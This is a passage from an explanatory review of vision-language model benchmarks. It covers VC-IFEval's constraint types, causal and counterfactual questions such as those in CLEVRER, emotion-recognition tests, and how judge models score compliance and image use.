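| TOTAL 5.00 | TOTAL 8.00 | 1/10 = 0.10 | Fail |
| TOTAL 5.00 | TOTAL 50.00 | 1/11 = 0.09 | Pass |
| Whole receipt | Nine wrong digits | 9/100 = 0.09 | Pass |
| Whole receipt | Ten wrong digits | 10/100 = 0.10 | Fail |
| Whole receipt | A perfect copy, with "Here is the text:" on a line above it | 18/118 = 0.15 | Fail |

A model fails if it gets one character wrong in a ten-character text, although it can add one extra character and still pass. In a 100-character text, it could get every digit of the milk, bread and apple prices wrong and still pass.

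This test suits its purpose fairly well, though it would be a poor test of accounting. Xiao and colleagues use clear, high-contrast lettering, so misreadings should be rare, and a response that carries out the written request will usually look very different from a copy of it. The last row is more of a problem, because a model that follows the user's instruction perfectly can fail for adding a polite introduction.

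Xiao and colleagues report each model's score on the whole benchmark with and without these items.

| Model | Without these items | With them |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 73.4% | 76.8% |

MiMo-VL and InternVL3.5 evidently did much worse on these items than on the rest of the benchmark, while MiniCPM-V did better. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since all three are fairly small. The overall scores don't show how often each model carried out the written request, and the comparison includes none of the leading commercial models.

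## What do causal and counterfactual constraints test?

Causal and counterfactual constraints concern things the picture does not show, such as what led to the scene, what will follow, or how it would differ if something changed, whereas questions about position, colour, number or text can usually be answered from the picture. In VC-IFEval's causal example, the model must say what is most likely to happen next, and in its counterfactual example, how the atmosphere would change at night. A model may be able to meet both constraints by recalling what usually happens in similar scenes.

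### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Suppose a photograph shows a glass falling towards a tiled floor.

- **Association** concerns what tends to occur together: "Do glasses that fall on floors like this usually break?"
- **Intervention** concerns the effect of an action: "Would laying carpet here prevent breakages?"
- **Counterfactual** concerns how a past event could have gone differently: "This glass broke. Would it have broken on carpet?"

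The same records can lead to different answers at each level. In this invented example, 200 glasses fall. Most that land on tiles are tumblers from the kitchen, and most that land on carpet are wine glasses, which are more fragile.

| Floor | Tumblers broken | Wine glasses broken | All glasses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 40 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Carpet | 0 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 40 of 100 |

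Assume that the kind of glass is the only relevant difference between the rooms.

1. **Association:** 40 of the 100 glasses that fell on carpet broke, so P(broken | carpet) is 40%.
2. **Intervention:** If someone carpeted every room, all 100 tumblers would survive and half of the 100 wine glasses would break. P(broken | do(carpet)) is therefore 50/200, or 25%. The "do" marks an action, as opposed to an observation.
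3. **Counterfactual:** A glass has broken on tiles, but the photograph is too blurred to show which kind it was. Of the 60 glasses that broke on tiles, 40 were tumblers, which would have survived on carpet, and 20 were wine glasses, half of which would have broken. The chance that this glass would have broken anyway is 10/60, or 17%.

Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring what is hidden from what happened (the glass was probably a tumbler), changing one thing (the floor), and working out the result.

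The question "What happens next?" tests association when nobody intervenes in the scene. Cui (2025) points out in *CausalPool* that a model might correctly predict that a dropped glass will shatter only because it associates images of falling objects with images of broken pieces. That prediction would not show that the model can identify what could keep the glass from breaking.

Motamed (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, sets out a more general argument that models trained to predict how videos continue have great difficulty telling causes from correlations, because their training never includes the effects of their own actions. The argument is weaker for vision-language models, which are also trained on many written descriptions of experiments and accidents.

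Even "why" questions can often be answered without causal reasoning. Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models*, examined 100 causal questions from VCR, a collection of multiple-choice questions about film scenes. A model could answer 46 of them just by recognising objects and activities. One of these asks why a person is holding on to a rope. The wrong options mention train tracks, climbing over the boat and tying the rope to something, none of which is in the picture, so a model can find the correct answer, "To keep from being washed away," by elimination.

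### CLEVRER's four types of question

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extends CLEVR's approach to video. It has about 305,000 questions on 20,000 generated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop.

Suppose a video shows a red ball knocking a blue cube into a green cylinder. A yellow ball then rolls through the place where the cube had been and is heading for a purple cylinder when the video ends.

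| Type | Example | Answer | Questions in CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What colour is the object that the cube hits? | Green | 219,918 |
| Explanatory | What is responsible for the cube hitting the green cylinder? | The red ball's collision with the cube | 33,811 |
| Predictive | What will happen next? | The yellow ball will hit the purple cylinder | 14,298 |
| Counterfactual | What would happen without the red ball? | The yellow ball would hit the cube | 37,253 |

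The answer to the counterfactual question is an event that never occurs in the video. A model that only deleted the red ball's collision from the list of events would miss it. *PhysMind* (2026) explains that removing an object can change every later collision, so a model has to work through the altered scene from the start.

Simulation can provide correct answers to predictive and counterfactual questions. CLEVRER's physics engine calculates seven seconds of motion, but the video shows only the first five, and the last two provide the answers to the predictive questions. For a counterfactual question, a computer can remove an object, such as a red ball, and run the scene again. A photograph of real objects provides neither kind of answer. A longer video could show what happened next, but nobody can film the same moment again with one thing changed.

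The explanatory answers have a weaker basis. Yi and colleagues treat one event as the cause of another if it comes immediately before it and involves the same object. They also count the causes of that cause. Under this rule, a light touch that barely alters a ball's path is a cause of that ball's next collision, even if the collision would have happened anyway. The explanatory and counterfactual answers can therefore imply different things about whether the touch mattered.

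#### Scores in 2026

In 2019, Yi and colleagues adapted existing models for CLEVRER. The best of these answered 86% of the descriptive questions but only 25% of the counterfactual ones. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 of the CLEVRER videos. Its system, ATW, lets a model rebuild the scene in a physics simulator and experiment with it, as does PhysMind.

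| Questions answered correctly (%) | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| ATW (using Gemini 3 Flash) | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored 34 points lower on counterfactual questions than on predictive ones, but part of this gap comes from the format. A model gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly, and predictive questions have two options while counterfactual questions have up to four. If its errors were independent, a model that judges 90% of options correctly would get about 81% of two-option questions right but only 66% of four-option ones. GPT-5.5 judged 90.7% of individual options correctly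 on predictive questions and 76.7% on counterfactual ones, a gap of 14 points.

GPT-5.5 also received only eight frames of each video, whereas the Gemini models received the whole video. It might have done better with more frames, since a collision can easily happen between two of them.

Zeng and colleagues also used 100 of the videos to look for the source of the difficulty. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the outlines, positions and paths of the objects, its overall score rose from 35% to 42%, but it still got only 9.7% of the counterfactual questions right, about the same as guessing. When it could build and run a simulation, its counterfactual score rose to 70.8%. The main obstacle was evidently working out the new sequence of collisions, the last of the three steps in the glass example.

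However, a simulator does not always help. On ContPhy, a similar benchmark that includes liquids and soft materials, GPT-5.5 without a simulator answered 69.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for ATW. Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.2% on these questions both with and without the video, so the video apparently did not help it.

### Cause and effect in still pictures

#### Reversed captions

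Weng and colleagues tested whether models can tell a cause from its effect in a photograph. They took "why" questions from two existing collections and turned each question and its answer into two captions, one correct and one with the cause and effect swapped. The model has to pick the correct one. For example, one correct caption is "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain", and the wrong version says that the umbrella causes the rain. The two benchmarks, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, have 1,947 and 3,511 images. Each image has 12 pairs of captions, which use different causal phrases such as "is due to" and "leads to".

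| Accuracy (%) | VQA-Causal | VCR-Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP (larger version) | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| NegCLIP | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5, without the image | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| People | 99.2 | 98.2 |

A control test ruled out the simplest explanation, that the models could not recognise what was in the pictures. The test paired VQA-Causal images with four separate statements, such as "It is raining" and "It is sunny", and nine models had to score the two true ones highest. They succeeded between 72% and 96% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

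The averages hide a consistent bias in at least one model, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on word order. On VQA-Causal, it averaged about 65% with the seven phrases that put the effect first, such as "is caused by", but about 31% with the five that put the cause first, such as "leads to". NegCLIP seems to score captions higher when they begin with the effect (the woman rather than the rain), whichever causal direction they state. Its high and low scores nearly cancel out in the overall average, which makes the model look as if it were guessing.

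A more serious problem is that a person could choose the right caption for the umbrella item without seeing the picture, because holding an umbrella never causes rain. Weng and colleagues included Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA 1.5, to show that text alone isn't enough. But Vicuna is a small, old model, and its failure doesn't show that a better language model would also fail. The test is better evidence about how models handle causal language than about whether they recognize causes in images.

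Training data may explain part of the weakness. In a sample of 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, only about 0.08% contained an explicit causal expression. When Weng and colleagues trained NegCLIP on captions with the causes reversed, its score rose from 50.9% to 61.5% on VQA-Causal and from 51.3% to 57.4% on VCR-Causal. They tested none of the leading commercial models, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

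#### Two pictures and a missing link

*Multimodal Causal Reasoning Benchmark* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MuCR, which shows a cause and its effect in separate pictures. Volunteers wrote 400 pairs of captions, a language model added details such as clothing and surroundings, and image generators produced 24 pictures for each pair. The volunteers then chose the best two.

The benchmark has three parts:

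- The model sees the cause and picks its effect from four pictures, or sees the effect and picks its cause.
- It sees both pictures and picks the phrase that links them from four options. For dark clouds followed by a person caught in a storm, the answer is "bad weather".
- It explains the link in its own words, and the score depends on how closely the explanation matches three written by people.

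GPT-4V, the best model at the time, did worse than people, and open models such as LLaVA 1.6 did much worse than GPT-4V. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to models' reliance on prior knowledge about causes, which can lead them to ignore the images.

A model may be able to do the first part without causal reasoning. Each person wears the same clothes in both pictures so that the pair looks coherent. The captions were written in groups of four, with similar causes but different people and settings. If the wrong options come from the same group, a model could find the effect by matching the clothes. The third part has a similar weakness, because half of the score is for describing the two pictures rather than explaining the connection between them.

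### Questions about real video

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses real video to avoid both the artificial scenes of simulation and questions that only test recognition. It has five types of question: descriptive, anticipation, planning, hypothetical and counterfactual. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark includes safeguards against answering from patterns in the text, and that the leading models of the time scored well below people, particularly on anticipation and hypothetical questions.

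Anticipation is a form of prediction, which belongs to the lowest level of Pearl's scheme. It was one of the hardest question types in CausalVQA, but GPT-5.5 did best on prediction in CLEVRER. Pearl's levels classify questions by the kind of knowledge they require, not by difficulty. For example, predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next can be much harder than working out where a ball would have rolled.

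Showing models the changed scene seems to help with real video too. *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) describes a test in which models received the original CausalVQA video followed by a generated, altered version of it. The extra video helped most with anticipation, hypothetical and counterfactual questions, and less with description and planning.

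Real video has no simulator to supply the counterfactual answers, so people have to write them. For *DMC-CF* (2026), annotators watched each video, recorded its causes and effects, and wrote three counterfactual questions about each cause, with answers and reasoning. One example is what would happen if a wooden board were perfectly smooth. Such answers are reliable when the consequence is obvious, such as a box staying where it is if nobody pushes it, but less reliable when the outcome depends on exact speeds or distances. *CaST-Bench* (2026) also includes social counterfactuals, which are even harder to verify because no physics engine can calculate how someone would have reacted to a different remark.

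### Counterfactual questions and counterfactual images

Researchers use "counterfactual" for two nearly opposite tests. A counterfactual question is about a hypothetical change to an ordinary picture, while a counterfactual image already contains something unusual that the model has to report. The table gives an example of each, based on the café photograph.

| | Counterfactual question | Counterfactual image |
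|---|---|---|
| Picture | The original photograph, with three blue chairs and two red ones | An edited version in which the bicycle has three wheels |
| Question | How many chairs would be left if someone removed the red ones? | How many wheels does the bicycle have? |
| Correct answer | Three | Three |
| Likely error | Five, the number in the picture | Two, the usual number |

A model can fail the chair question by relying too much on the picture and the bicycle question by relying on it too little, so a single "counterfactual" score that combined the two would be hard to interpret. Training a model to rely more on the image might improve its answers about altered images without improving its ability to reason about hypothetical situations.

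C-VQA, which Letian Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, adds an imagined change to ordinary questions about images, as in the chair example. These counterfactual questions can have recorded answers even though the images are photographs, because the question states the change and the rest is counting or simple logic. A model does not have to work out how removing the chairs would affect the street. C-VQA therefore tests imagination, but much of it does not require the kind of causal calculation that CLEVRER does.

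*VLM Reality Check*, a benchmark from a 2026 computer vision workshop, mainly measures how much a model's accuracy falls between original and edited photographs. The edits replace the background, shift colours, remove objects, strip textures or mirror the picture. The benchmark has 95,317 questions in 14 categories, based on 1,868 photographs and 27,728 edited versions. The reported average drop is 6.9 points for GPT-5.2, 7.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.1 for Falcon 3.

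These figures are not reliable enough to support firm conclusions. For background changes, the reported average drop across all models on the targeted category is 32.4 points, but the largest drop reported for any single model is 22.7. The other four edits show similar contradictions. The list of models also includes vision versions of DeepSeek-V3 and DBRX, which their developers released as text-only models.

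Many of the edits also don't contradict any expectation. Removing one of the café's five chairs leaves an ordinary photograph of four chairs, and a mirrored street still looks like a normal street. A lower score on these images could come from traces of the editing or from a harder question. Images with extra legs or wheels, as in CounterCount, better test whether a model relies on what the image shows.

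Longer reasoning only partly helped models count correctly in Vo and colleagues' altered images. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote more reasoning before answering, then declined. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as the word "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy further.

### The same street at night

VC-IFEval's counterfactual example is "Explain how the scene's atmosphere would change if it were nighttime." For the café photograph, a model could write that the street would be darker and quieter, with artificial light giving it a more mysterious mood. That answer would fit almost any outdoor photograph taken by day. Although the prompt is worded as a counterfactual, a model can answer it by association alone, recalling what streets are like at night.

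A response can leave out the nighttime setting, get it wrong (for example, by mentioning sunshine), or contradict the picture, as when it describes customers ordering coffee at midnight despite the OPEN TILL 6 sign. Only the last error requires the image to detect, and the constraint as worded might not make it an error. "Nighttime" could mean five o'clock on a winter afternoon, when the café would still be open.

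The examples that He and colleagues published show only omissions. In one, the instruction for a photograph of a ski resort is to describe what would happen if the lift stopped and how the scene would change at another time of day. The response they label worse covers neither, and even the one they label better leaves out the time of day. None of the examples shows how the judge treats a wrong prediction.

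The ski instruction also contains one of its own answers, as some of the pipeline's spatial and comparative constraints do. It gives "a backlog near the lift" as a possible result of stopping the lift, and the preferred response predicts congestion there. Comparing that response with one written without the image might not reveal this, because the rest of the preferred response would still contain plenty of visual detail.

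A well-written explanation can also hide weak causal reasoning. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) compares the quality of models' causal explanations with their performance when they must first set out each link from cause to effect. The test has 49,500 questions about 5,500 images and covers all three of Pearl's levels of causation. Seven of the eight models scored more than 0.50 higher on the explanations, on a normalised scale. A judge model could easily reward a convincing paragraph about the night in the same way, even if the causal reasoning behind it is weak.

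Better wording would make the constraint easier to grade and harder to satisfy without using the image. For example, the prompt could be "Say whether the café would be open at midnight, and what in the picture tells you." This still requires the model to imagine another time of day, but it has a correct answer, and the evidence is on the sign in the picture.

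## What do mood, role-play and abstract-meaning constraints test?

Three of VC-IFEval's constraint types leave room for disagreement that the picture can't resolve: affective and atmospheric, perspective and role-play, and abstract and conceptual. Markers could use the sign over the café door to tell whether the café would be open at midnight, but still disagree about whether the street looks peaceful or lonely. Each type also has parts that a marker can check against the picture.

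### Three questions about mood

A question about the mood of the café photograph could mean any of these:

- What emotion does the boy's face show?
- What atmosphere do the light and the wet road create?
- What does someone feel when looking at the photograph?

Researchers use "expressed emotion" for what a person in an image appears to feel and "evoked emotion" for what the viewer feels. These can differ from each other and from the mood of the scene. For example, an image of a bored boy in a calm street might make a viewer nostalgic.

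Older image collections often confused the emotion a picture expresses with the emotion it evokes. In *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) showed each of 10,344 photographs to 20 people and asked which of eight emotions they felt. Photographs that earlier researchers had labelled "anger" received an average of 4.8 votes for anger and 7.2 for fear. Some of the old labels probably described the person in the picture, and an angry face can frighten the viewer.

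Newer benchmarks tend to test expressed and evoked emotion separately. *AICA-Bench* (2026) has one task for each, using still images. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does the same for video, but uses face detection to select videos with a clear face for the questions about expressed emotion and uses the rest for evoked emotion. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from differences between the two sets of videos.

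VC-IFEval's mood constraints are mainly about atmosphere, which is the hardest of the three to mark because the only evidence that a fairground looks cheerful is that most people describe it that way. Atmosphere differs from evoked emotion, since a person can see that the fairground looks cheerful without feeling cheerful. VC-IFEval doesn't clearly separate the two, because one of its task templates is about the mood a scene "evokes" and another is about how a viewer might feel.

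### Labels and scales

Benchmarks usually record emotions as fixed labels or as positions on continuous scales. Chen and colleagues used a common set of eight labels: amusement, anger, awe, contentment, disgust, excitement, fear and sadness. Continuous scales measure pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal), often from 1 to 9. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so some researchers add a scale for dominance, the degree of control a person feels, to distinguish them.

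Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MVEI & EmObserver* that labels are easier for people to understand and apply, while scales capture finer differences. A short list of labels can also leave out the right word. VC-IFEval's example of a mood constraint mentions "calm" and "tense", and neither is among the eight labels.

Scoring by label also counts all mistakes equally. If the recorded emotion is joy, "surprise" and "anger" are equally wrong, though surprise is much closer to joy. Gao and colleagues correct for this by looking up each emotion word's ratings on the three scales and giving more credit when the ratings of the model's words are close to those of the recorded ones. A model can't raise its score by listing every emotion, because the score falls when its list is longer than the recorded one.

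Models can predict average ratings on these scales quite well. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of one set of photographs correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for intensity. But GPT-4o's repeated answers varied less than different people's answers, so it matched the average rating better than the range of ratings.

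### Four tests and their human agreement

Four recent tests show how much human agreement depends on the question. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined EmoNet-Face-HQ, a test of expressed emotion. MultiEmo-Bench is about evoked emotion. In MVEI, by Wu and colleagues, a model must judge whether statements about images and emotions are correct. EmojiGrid, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Beyond Counting* at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, combines fine visual detail, logic and emotion.

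Two of the tests use kappa to measure agreement, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Test | What the model judges | Human agreement | Leading general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet-Face-HQ | How strongly a face shows each of 40 emotions | Kappa of 0.20 between two experts, or 0.47 on the five most reliable emotions | Kappa of 0.59 with an expert on those five (GLM-4.6V-Flash) |
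| MultiEmo-Bench | Which of eight emotions viewers feel | Correlation of 0.70 between two halves of the annotators | 51% on the most popular emotion (GPT-5) |
| MVEI | Whether a statement about an image and an emotion is correct | Kappa of 0.61 among five annotators | 82% (Seed-2.0-Pro), against 92% for people |
| EmojiGrid, emotion and meaning | What the emojis in a grid convey | No figure published | 69% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), against 95% for people |

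#### Faces

In EmoNet-Face-HQ, four psychology experts rated each emotion in 2,500 computer-generated portraits from 0 (absent) to 7. For one face, their ratings of relief were 7, 0, 0 and 3. No model can match all four experts on such a face, so none could get a perfect score.

Models originally seemed to do little better than guessing on this test, partly because one prompt required them to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, even if they detected only a few. With a prompt that lacked this requirement, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa on the five most reliable emotions rose from about 0 to 0.43.

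Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven open models a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating. On the five most reliable emotions, every model agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did.

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by matching their typical judgement, so higher agreement doesn't mean that it reads faces better than they do. Suppose three people judge whether each of ten faces looks sad, and each person differs from the majority on one face, with no two people differing on the same face. Any two of them agree on eight faces, but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with each of them on nine.

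A stricter comparison supports this explanation. When Hallmen and colleagues compared the average of three experts' ratings with the fourth expert's, kappa was 0.56. Only one of the eleven models scored clearly higher.

#### Viewers' feelings

GPT-5's score of 51% on MultiEmo-Bench is better than it looks because annotators often disagreed about the emotion. More than half of them chose the most popular emotion in only 47% of the photographs. In the rest, a randomly chosen annotator had at most a 50% chance of having picked it.

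Still, Chen and colleagues asked the models how much people in general would feel each emotion, and a model that predicted the crowd's response perfectly could do much better than any one person. Even that model would miss some answers, because another 20 annotators might have a different top emotion. About 9% of the photographs had a tie for the top emotion.

The full pattern of votes gives a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.63 with the votes, not far below the 0.70 correlation between two halves of the annotators. The photographs are also probably more ambiguous than usual, since about half were included because at least one of three models disagreed with the old label.

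#### Statements about emotions

MVEI gets more agreement by narrowing the question. Kappa was 0.81 for statements that give the image a background story before naming an emotion, and 0.51 for statements that explain why an image might evoke an emotion. Many of the false statements with a story name an emotion of the opposite kind, such as a negative one in place of a positive one, which makes them easier to reject.

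The story can also make the image less necessary. When Wu and colleagues replaced the images with a black rectangle, GLM-4.6V-Flash still correctly judged 69% of the statements with a story but only 45% of those with an explanation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One of the false statements is that an image might evoke joy because it shows a man in a colourful costume holding a flower. The mood is probably right, but the man is not holding a flower. InternVL3-78B detected this error and still accepted the statement because the scene was joyful.

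#### Emojis

Zhou and colleagues removed most of the disagreement in advance by sorting 150 face emojis into positive, negative and neutral groups. They arranged the emojis in 500 grids and had a program generate 29,339 questions, each with a single answer. The questions fall into nine categories, ranging from finding and counting emojis to hypothetical changes and overall emotion. Three people answered questions on a sample of 50 grids and scored 95% on emotion and meaning, which suggests that they accepted the researchers' sorting. But the sorting relies on the conventional meanings of symbols, which are much simpler than the mood of a street.

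Gemini 2.5 Pro may have scored 69% on emotion and meaning because it misread or miscounted the small faces, rather than because it has difficulty with emotion. It scored only 60% on counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model Zhou and colleagues tested, and it scored 71% on perception, 76% on relations and 73% on abstract thinking. These scores don't fit their conclusion that accuracy falls steadily from each of these categories to the next. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

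### What a marker can check

Role-play and abstract-meaning constraints also involve judgments of both fact and taste. Suppose a model must describe the café street from the point of view of the boy on the step and relate the scene to isolation. A marker could sort the sentences in its response like this.

| Sentence in the response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "A woman in a green coat is crossing the road." | Correct: she is in the picture |
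| "A dog is asleep beside the bicycle." | Wrong: there is no dog |
| "From across the road, the boy looks very small." | Wrong: it abandons the boy's viewpoint |
| "Everyone here has somewhere to go except me." | Relevant to isolation, but the picture can't confirm it |
| "The road is as wide as the sea." | A matter of taste |

Research on role-play makes a similar division. *MMRole* (2024) has separate scores for fluency, relevance to the image and consistency with the character's personality, among others. In *Through the Lens of Character* (2026), four researchers compared 100 pairs of dialogues and counted a win only if one model described the image more faithfully and also stayed in character better.

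Staying in character is easier to check when the character is well known. One persona in that study is Howard Wolowitz from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, so a marker can compare the response's tone and knowledge with his in the programme. The boy on the step has no established personality. His age limits what he is likely to know, but he could be bored, cheerful or frightened.

Abstract meaning is not entirely arbitrary either. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how strongly icons related to abstract concepts. The intended pairs averaged 3.86 and random pairs 1.85. They also checked whether ten concrete things associated with each icon were visible, and on average found fewer than one missing. A benchmark could likewise score the details a response cites separately from how well they fit the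 idea.

The creators of icons, cartoons and memes usually intended a meaning, so a grader can compare interpretations with it. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), nearly all the models became much worse at detecting metaphors in two collections of memes when given only the picture or only the words. Most street photographs, by contrast, have no intended metaphor. VC-IFEval's example of an abstract constraint offers two nearly opposite ideas, one of which is isolation, and a capable writer could probably connect the café photograph to either.

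### Should a benchmark keep these types?

The best reason to keep mood, role-play and abstract-meaning constraints in benchmarks is that people ask models for captions with a certain mood, stories in a child's voice and help with interpreting a picture. A benchmark without these requests can't show whether a model handles them well. Human agreement on many of these constraints is also well above chance, so the scores can be somewhat informative.

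The main objection to mood, role-play and abstract-meaning constraints is that a judge model may reward fluent prose that would fit almost any picture, such as a stock description of a street at night. Xiao and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for covering too few kinds of verifiable instruction, and they give such instructions more weight in their own benchmark.

Evidence on automatic marking is mixed. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) tests whether image generators can express abstract concepts. Three people's scores for the same images correlated at 0.62 on average, but automatic scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.36. *M³R-Bench* (2026), which requires explanations of metaphors to cite evidence from the item, reports close agreement between people and Gemini on 200 examples. Requiring evidence may make explanations easier to mark, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

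The ski-resort examples from VC-IFEval's pipeline show both problems, human disagreement and generic prose. Two annotators checked one response against five constraints and disagreed only on "Consider the overall mood and atmosphere." The response did discuss the atmosphere, so they may have disagreed about how much discussion was enough. He et al. report overall agreement of 0.86 but don't break it down by constraint type. The instruction in a related training example contains its own answer, as do several others in the pipeline. It calls the mood "calm yet active", and the preferred response repeats the phrase.

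Mood, role-play and abstract-meaning constraints are worth keeping if a benchmark scores their checkable parts separately and publishes human agreement for the rest. VC-IFEval combines all constraints into one score. In its sample set for a street scene, two of the six constraints are about mood and a police officer's viewpoint. If the judge passes both for good writing alone, a model gets a third of the compliance points without counting any vehicles.

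## How is a response scored, and did the model use the image?

Benchmarks score responses mainly by comparing them with a recorded answer, running a program that checks a rule, or asking a judge model. The scoring method limits which categories a benchmark can include and affects which mistakes it will miss.

Comparing a response with a recorded answer suits constraints that have only one correct answer, such as the colour of the bicycle or the number of blue chairs. Many benchmarks turn these into multiple-choice questions so that a program can read the response easily. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), for example, models are instructed to give only the letter of an option. The program takes the first valid letter it finds and marks the response wrong if there is none. If a model instead wrote "A careful look suggests C", the program could therefore record its answer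 as A.

This kind of marking is consistent, but it depends on the answer key. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 18 widely used benchmarks containing 23,250 items. Twelve models all failed on 695 of these items, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective. Typical defects were wrong recorded answers, questions with several reasonable answers, and marking programs that rejected correct responses because of a synonym or rounding difference. Model-written keys need especially careful checking. In Singla and colleagues' benchmark, human reviewers corrected 43% of the model-generated answers to the hardest set of questions.

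Checking responses with code works best for output constraints. In MM-IFEval, a language model reads a constraint such as "write between 20 and 30 words" and extracts the two limits, and a program then counts the words. Ding and colleagues use this method because even GPT-4o has trouble judging word counts or how often a word appears. For a visual constraint, the program would also need a record of what the picture shows. If the picture shows three blue chairs, the program could search the response for "three", but it might wrongly accept "three people are sitting outside". Transcription is easier to check, because a program can measure the edit distance from the correct text.

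A judge model needs no recorded answer, so it can score all ten of VC-IFEval's constraint types. It can assess one response alone, compare two responses, or compare a response with a reference answer. Ding and colleagues compare two responses for tone, style and role-play. The tested model answers the same prompt again without the constraint, and the judge decides whether the constraint changed the response as it should have.

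| Method | What it needs | Visual constraints it can handle | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or multiple choice | A recorded answer | Attribute, comparative, counting, text reading, and spatial or causal questions with one answer | Rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Rules run as code | A condition that a program can test | Transcriptions and counts, if the correct answer is on record | Passing the right word in the wrong sentence |
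| Judge model | The instruction, the response and usually the image | All ten types | Passing a fluent response that contains false details |

### Constraint-following accuracy

GPT-4o does all the scoring in VC-IFEval. Half of the score is constraint-following accuracy (CFA), for which GPT-4o receives the image, the task, the constraints and the response, and marks each constraint separately. It is prompted to rely on the visual evidence, give one point if the response completely satisfies the constraint and zero otherwise, and briefly explain each verdict.

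He and colleagues describe the next step in two inconsistent ways. They write that the verdicts for an item become one binary score, but also that CFA is the proportion of satisfied constraints across the dataset. Suppose a model meets exactly five of six constraints on every item. Its CFA is 83% if CFA is the share of constraints satisfied, and zero if an item counts only when the response meets all six. If an item counts when the response meets at least 83% of its constraints, the threshold He and colleagues used when people checked their training data, the model's CFA is 100%.

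### The image influence score

The other half of the score, the image influence score (IIS), is meant to catch responses that a model could have written without the image. The model answers the same prompt twice, once with the image and once without. GPT-4o then compares the responses and returns "Influenced" or "Not influenced". It should choose "Influenced" if the response written with the image has plausible visual details that the other lacks or gets wrong, or if visual cues lead the two to different conclusions.

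He et al. present IIS as a test of whether the image improves compliance, but the prompt asks only whether the image influenced the response. The prompt also tells GPT-4o not to assume that it can see the image, so GPT-4o cannot check the response's details against it. A response that described a café with five blue chairs and a sleeping dog could count as influenced just as easily as one that described three blue chairs and no dog.

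Even a real difference between the two responses is weak evidence that the model used the image properly. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, also compared responses with and without images, but sorted them into three groups:

- If the model admits that it can't answer without the image, they assume that its other response used the image.
- If the two responses give the same answer in similar words, they assume that the model probably didn't need the image.
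- If the model invents visual details when it has no image, and its other response differs, they label the case ambiguous. The response with the image may describe the real picture, or it may be another invention.

IIS has no ambiguous group, so many of these cases would probably count as influenced.

How a model responds without an image can also affect its IIS. If it writes "I can't see an image", almost any description of the real picture will seem influenced by the image in comparison. A model that invents a convincing street scene may score lower, even if it uses real images equally well. Such inventions are common. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

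GPT-4o also gives one influence verdict for the whole response, which makes IIS unsuitable for comparing categories. If a model counts the chairs correctly and then describes the street at midnight in stock phrases, the correct count alone may be enough for GPT-4o to label the whole response "Influenced".

### The combined score

The final score is the average of the two parts over N items:

S = (1/2N) Σ(CFAᵢ + IISᵢ)

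Very different models can get the same result, as in this invented example.

| | CFA | IIS | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
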